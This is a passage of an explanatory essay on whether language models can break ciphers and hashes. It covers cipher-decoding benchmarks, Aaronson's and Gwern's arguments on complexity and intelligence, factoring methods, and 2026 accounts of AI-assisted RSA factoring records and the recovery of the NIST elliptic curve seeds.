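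One could try training a network on weakened versions of a cipher or hash before the full one, as Tao and Barkeshli did with smaller generators. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) reports that neural networks can partly reverse some hash functions cut down to a few rounds. But each added round can make the task enormously harder. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known attacks on AES take about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven, and the full cipher has at least ten. Networks trained to detect patterns in weakened ciphers do not generalize to the full number of rounds, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). Web pages also normally contain the output of full ciphers, so ordinary training text would not supply the easier stages.

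### Decoding ciphers with and without written reasoning

A language model can do more steps if it writes them down, which helps it decode shift ciphers. These ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT models on such ciphers and found that they were less accurate on shifts that are rare online. Their badly wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations instead of the message.

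Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words to decode from a shift cipher. When it had to answer at once, it scored zero on most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time in writing, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Accuracy depended partly on how plausible the answer was, ranging from 26% for nonsense strings to 70% for common words. It was also unusually high for a shift of 13, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers.

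The algorithm for decoding a shift cipher is already known, so these failures came from the model and its training. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained specifically to reason, did substantially better than earlier models, although it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on nine simple ciphers, showing the model three examples of plaintext and ciphertext each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 26% of the problems, compared with 10% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45%. No model solved more than about 7% of the problems using the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter. A single wrong character counted as failure, so a model that got 99% of characters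 right would get a typical 134-character message entirely right only about a quarter of the time.

Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have also failed to solve some simple ciphers. *Rashid* (2026) replaced the letters of Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts according to a secret table and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher and translate them. The model consistently misidentified the underlying language as English. People have solved this kind of cipher for centuries by counting how often each symbol appears.

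Computing a hash in writing is much harder. SHA-256 takes roughly 2,000 operations on 32-bit numbers even for a short text, and an error in almost any of them makes the hash wrong. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time would finish without an error only about 14% of the time. A model that can run a program can compute the hash easily.

Running programs also lets current models attack ciphers in ways that a predictor can't. Fluri and colleagues gave five models the source code of 191 cryptographic schemes and let them write and test attacks. People had already published practical attacks on 49 of these schemes, and the models broke between 32 and 42 of those. The researchers knew of no practical attack on the other 142, and the models broke between 6 and 12 of those at full strength. Two models independently found a previously unknown way to recover the full 128-bit key of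 the encryption scheme SpoC. These attacks often exploited flaws in a scheme's design or code, and a network trained only on the scheme's ciphertexts would have access to neither.

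## Whether breaking codes is a matter of intelligence or of computation

Two of the AI models that attacked cryptographic schemes by writing programs found a previously unpublished way to recover SpoC's secret key. Most people would call that intelligent, but few would say the same of a program that recovers a password by hashing a billion candidates. People disagree about whether a predictor's failure to recover the text behind a hash counts against its intelligence. Some think only computing power matters here, so any mind would fail. Others reply that nobody has proved the task impossible, and that intelligence is useful for finding faster methods.

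### Hard for people and computers alike

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses "sword-in-the-stone tests", tasks that people can supposedly do and computers can't. Aaronson thinks factoring would make a poor test because it is hard for both, and computers are clearly better at it. He explains that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that experience suggests it is at least as hard for people as for computers.

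If a computer could imitate a brain efficiently, it could quickly break any code that a person could break quickly. So if no fast algorithm for breaking a code exists, no person can break it quickly, and neither can any more intelligent being that a computer could imitate efficiently. Even if brains can do things that no efficient program can, Aaronson would expect the difference to show up in something like painting or poetry, not in factoring.

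On this view, breaking a code proves as little about a system's intelligence as failing to break one. A program that tries every key in turn takes a few lines of code. On hardware that tests a billion keys a second, it can try all the 40-bit keys in under twenty minutes, but the same program, with the same intelligence, would never finish with 256-bit keys.

Aaronson describes an even less intelligent way to succeed. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a finite table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but a program that looked up its replies there would pass. Some philosophers answer that a program small and fast enough to exist would be different, because only concepts and an ability to reason could explain its success. Aaronson finds this argument interesting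 but does not commit to it.

The same answer works less well for factoring. No table could hold all the 896-bit products, so a short program that factored them quickly would have to use some deep fact about numbers. But the person who discovered that fact would be the one who understood it, not the program. Similarly, nobody thinks that the graphics-card program that factors a 100-digit number in two minutes understands the clever mathematics it uses.

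### Knowing how to multiply

Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly tell whether 43 × 37 is 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9, but the same people may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether these people know the factors.

Formal theories of knowledge usually imply that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, as the ideal predictor does. Aaronson suggests that knowing is often better understood as knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can consistently have a fast method for multiplying any two numbers but no fast method for factoring their product. A network that has memorised the factors of RSA-896 can give the answer for that number but has no method for factoring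 others.

Know-how need not spread in the same way as facts. In 1965 Alan Cobham proposed axioms that start from simple operations such as adding, multiplying and reading off one binary digit. If f and g are efficient, so is f(g(x)), and a restricted rule for repetition allows longer calculations. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, so someone who started with a few basic skills and combined them in every way the axioms allow still could not compute everything.

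A person who had every polynomial-time method, including those nobody has discovered, would have a fast way to factor if one exists. Real people and networks may lack a fast method either because none exists or because they haven't found it, and their failure is due to the problem alone only in the first case.

### Methods that nobody has ruled out

Nobody has proved that factoring or reversing a hash has no fast method. Aaronson mentions known obstacles to such proofs, and one of them comes from pseudorandomness. A natural way to prove that a function is hard to compute is to find a quickly checkable property that most random functions have and easy functions lack. This can't work if secure pseudorandom functions exist. They are easy to compute, so the check would distinguish them from random functions, which no efficient check can do.

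Research in 2026 proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture about hardness. The proof, which Eisele credits to a research version of Claude, concerns calculations built from addition and multiplication, so it does not rule out a fast method for factoring numbers or breaking hashes.

The history of factoring is a better argument for the importance of ideas. One can factor 8051 without trial division by noticing that it equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97.

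With 1649 the trick takes longer to work, but one can combine near misses. The number 41² is 32 more than 1649, and 43² is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6400, or 80². It follows that (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, the number

114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194

is a multiple of 1649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and the largest that divides both 194 and 1649 is 97. These are the factors.

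The number field sieve, the best published method for large numbers on ordinary computers, develops this idea. It collects a huge supply of numbers that have only small prime factors, as 32 and 200 do, and combines them into squares. The usual estimate of its running time on a number N is

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The general number field sieve would take about 4 × 10²⁴ steps to factor RSA-896, while trial division would have to go through about 2 × 10¹³² primes. Mathematicians made up this difference of more than a hundred powers of ten by thinking of better algorithms, which no increase in hardware could have done.

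Past success doesn't guarantee more. The sieve is still far from polynomial time, and since the early 1990s nobody has published a method for ordinary computers whose running time grows clearly more slowly. An efficient factoring program might also exist but be intractable to find. Aaronson credits this possibility to the mathematician Gil Kalai, who raised it about programs that could hold a human conversation, but it applies equally to factoring.

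Discovery is itself a computational problem. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that searches for mathematical proofs of up to n symbols. If its running time grew only in proportion to n or n², he said, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. Checking a proof is easy, so if P = NP, finding one of reasonable length would be easy too. If P ≠ NP, no method finds every short proof quickly, and even a brilliant researcher may fail to find one.

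People still find some proofs much faster than a simple search would. Aaronson's example is the proof that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Given the problem as a logical formula, a standard satisfiability program tries arrangements for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. In 2011 he thought people were better "for now" at noticing such patterns, and suggested that designing faster algorithms might be a problem of this type. AI models have since proved theorems in his field.

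The two sides can agree that research takes intelligence and that this intelligence is also a form of computation. They still disagree about whether a well-designed hash contains any pattern left to find, and nobody can settle that by studying the minds that have failed to find one.

### Gwern on complexity and ability

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI can't become much more powerful than people. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* attributes versions of this argument to Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. Roughly, the argument is that most problems worth solving get steeply harder as they grow, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can, and gains little by doing so.

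By the formula for the number field sieve, a thousand times as much computing power would raise the factoring record only from 896 bits to about 1,170. But the extra bits would matter a great deal, because some old devices still rely on 1,024-bit keys. Gwern makes the more general point that a slight advantage can be decisive in a competition.

Gwern also argues that the hardness results seldom apply to the tasks people face. For instance, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in the worst case, but programmers found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise dismisses complexity theory as a practical limit, arguing that its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case.

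These replies are convincing for route planning but not for hashes. One-way functions are by definition hard to invert on typical inputs, even for algorithms that use random numbers. Approximation doesn't help much either, because nothing in a hash indicates that a guess was close.

A more useful reply is that an intelligent attacker can change the problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) got around encryption by planting hardware in computers sent through the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. Whether factoring is hard is often one of the least important influences on a system's security. A predictor has a few tricks of this kind, such as recognising a famous hash or trying common passwords. But if a page contains only a hash followed by a random password, the predictor has no person or device to exploit.

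Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, and quotes Aaronson to similar effect. Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit brains and computers alike, and that robots would not have to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Both writers therefore give a reason not to infer much about a model's general ability from its failure on hashes, but neither makes the stronger claim that intelligence is irrelevant to codebreaking.

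### Running a method, scaling it up and finding a new one

The dispute becomes clearer if we ask what the codebreaker contributed. The least demanding contribution is to run a known method on a problem it can solve. McPherrin (2026) gives an example in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. He wondered whether any web browser had ever trusted a key small enough for him to factor, and in archived copies of Netscape 4.51, from March 1999, he found a 512-bit key belonging to E-Certify, a defunct Canadian company. It took some imagination to find the key, but he could then get its two primes without any by running CADO-NFS, a public program for the number field sieve, on his desktop computer.

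Larger computations are harder to organise. Someone has to divide the calculation among many machines, adapt the software to them and keep everything running. This takes skill and sometimes a lot of money, but it barely changes the number of steps.

Discovering a new method or an unsuspected regularity reduces the number of steps. The quadratic trick for 8051 is a small example. Only this kind of success can show that people had overestimated the achievable loss on some text because they didn't know how to predict it. The other two kinds show that a known calculation has become feasible.

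One project can involve all of these. The distinction is still useful for understanding three events of 2026, which reports sometimes grouped as evidence that AI was breaking cryptography.

### The RSA records of September

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit prime on X with the words "divides RSA-260". The first accounts of how he had found it conflicted. Hall wrote the next day in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted that Cognition's AI agent Devin had posted something different. Lu said, probably as a joke, that he had used only "good old paper and pencil".

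Lu can't have factored RSA-260 by trying primes one after another until one divided evenly, as Hall supposed, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics cards and AI agents. RSA-260 was a natural next step in any case. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped factor RSA-250 in 2020, told Hall he expected RSA-260 to cost about three times as much.

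The account of RSA-896, which Weis factored sixteen days later, is clearer. According to technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on graphics cards and managed the calculation as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 cards, using their idle time. The calculation took thirty GPU-years of work over ten days, so about 1,100 cards were busy on average. Weis wrote that the work had not meaningfully sped up the number field sieve. The technews article suggests that Claude probably contributed more tedious integration work than clever design.

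The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* lists a third record from 2026, the 895-bit RSA-270, and describes all three as "faster engineering, not a math break". The records are results of organised computation. Adapting a large program to different hardware is skilled work that would have taken human specialists a few years earlier, so AI's part in the records is evidence of programming ability, but not of a new insight into numbers.

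The same formula as before shows how far such engineering can go. It makes a 1,024-bit number about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. That is a little over five months on 2,048 cards working full time, which fits Weis's warning that many organisations could now break such keys. For a 2,048-bit number, *Is RSA broken?* estimates a factor of about 35 billion. This comes to a trillion GPU-years, or a hundred thousand years on ten million cards. (The estimates are rough, and Cook's is lower.)

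The factoring records therefore don't change the case for "no efficient predictor", which refers to how the work grows with the length of the number. Factoring a number of a particular size came to take less work, but the work still grows with length in the same way.

They also don't show what a network can do in a single pass, meaning one run through its layers for each token. Thirty GPU-years is about a hundred billion times as long as a pass that takes a hundredth of a second on one GPU. Claude wrote and ran software that did the factoring outside the network. If the same model had been given the product and asked to continue immediately with the smaller prime, it would have been in the same position as any other predictor.

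### Curve seeds that came from a clock

The case of October 2026 concerned unexplained numbers in ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures that became a US standard in 2000. ECDSA relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with particular coefficients. To show that nobody had picked a coefficient for a hidden weakness, the standard derives it by hashing a published 160-bit string, called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and they had puzzled people for a quarter of a century. The seed for P-256, the most popular curve, begins C49D3608.

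The hash made it hard to choose a coefficient directly, but the NSA could have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve, so people wanted to know how it had chosen the seeds. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, was said to have hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgotten the exact words. If so, one could find the seeds by hashing plausible phrases, as Michael DeBono later did with the title of an unpublished paper. People looked for the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

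The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that many programming systems include, not from a phrase. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story about a joke, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the procedure.

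The program that made the seeds started the generator with the time from the computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970. It then took bytes from the generator one at a time. Every 20 bytes formed a candidate seed, which the program rejected if the resulting curve failed certain tests. For P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed is the 1,842nd candidate.

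This is a discovery of a hidden regularity, and one can measure it in bits. A predictor without a model of how the seeds were produced loses 160 bits on each one. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so 26 bits specify the starting time. Another 13 bits specify a position among the first 8,000 candidates, which covers all the curves Valsorda lists. A predictor with a model of the procedure would therefore need to lose only about 39 bits, or five of the seed's 20 bytes, and could calculate the rest. Checking every starting time and position takes about 10¹³ steps of the generator, which an ordinary computer could do within a day.

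Valsorda uses a similar count to argue against a backdoor. Most candidates fail the tests, so even if the NSA had chosen freely among all those seconds and the first 16 usable candidates for each, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom. The best-known suggestion for how it might have hidden a weakness required about 70 bits.

Some of the remaining bits are still unexplained. Valsorda lists 21 candidates that pass all the known tests, but the standards contain only ten of them, and neither he nor Anthropic's team found why the others are missing. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that one seed for another family of curves and most of the base points (the starting points for calculations on each curve) are also unexplained. The pattern of missing candidates looks like noise to everyone who has examined it, but it may have a cause as simple as the clock.

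The discovery is a good reason to distrust the inference from "nobody can predict this" to "no efficient predictor can", because people had treated the seeds as unexplained for years even though the achievable loss on them was low the whole time. But the seeds were never good evidence for a cryptographic gap. They came from drand48, a linear congruential generator with m = 2⁴⁸, and cryptographers have long known how to predict such generators. Claude found which weak generator had produced the text, but did not break a strong one or reverse SHA-1, the hash function that turns seeds into coefficients.

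It is also unclear how much intelligence the answer took. Programmers in the 1990s often used the clock to seed a standard random number generator, and anyone who thought of this could have tested it with little computation. The hard part was doubting the story about the joke. The person who asked Claude had not told it that story, which may have helped.

Half an hour is 180,000 times as long as a single pass that takes a hundredth of a second. The standard prints the seed but not the time, so a network that had never seen the seed would have to recognise the output of drand48 from a few bytes and work out its state before the next character. The networks that learned to predict similar generators had trained only on sequences from them, and on a great many. A language model today may well predict the rest of the P-256 seed after "C49D", but only because so many documents and programs contain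 it.

### The weaknesses announced in December

Anthropic and OpenAI gave little detail in their joint statement of December 5. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which makes them different from programming errors and stolen keys. They also said the findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of those standards. Both companies intended to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

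The discovery has some outside confirmation. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. The centre, which the NSA had briefed, said that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

The companies are withholding the names of the algorithms and the methods, as well as exactly when they made the discoveries. The statement also leaves out how many operations an attack takes, how that number grows with the length of the key, and how the work was divided between the models and the researchers testing them. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell how much the achievable loss on any text has changed.

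The number of operations an attack takes matters most. Suppose the best known attack on some cipher took 2¹²⁸ operations and a new one took 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would rightly call this a serious weakness, since the new attack is 268 million times as fast. But no predictor could carry it out, so a predictor's loss on the cipher's output would not change. If the new attack took 2⁴⁰ operations, it would also be called a weakness, but a program could finish it in minutes, and people would have been wrong to treat the output as unpredictable.

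Even so, this is the strongest of the three cases for the view that codebreaking can depend on intelligence. The factoring records used a public method, and the seeds came from a generator that cryptographers already considered weak. Here, experts had recommended the systems, and more computers would not have revealed the weaknesses without an idea from a person or a model.

The case also bears on why people trust a cipher. The companies write that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is reasonable, but surviving attacks is evidence about the attackers as well as the cipher. If 25 years of attacks by people have failed, another year of attacks by similar people will probably fail too, but it is less clear what to expect from models that search differently and can try many more ideas. There is therefore less reason than before to be confident that a particular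 function has no efficient inverse, even if these findings don't touch that function.

The belief that some one-way function exists needs much less revision, because it requires only one secure function and the findings do not affect the post-quantum candidates.

Publishing the methods would not by itself enable a language model to predict the affected text in a single pass. A network can learn to explain an attack from a few pages of prose, but to carry it out in one pass, it must fit every step into its layers. Textbooks have described the number field sieve for decades, but a model that could explain it perfectly would still incur hundreds of bits of loss when predicting the smaller factor of a new 896-bit product, unless it could pause to run the algorithm.
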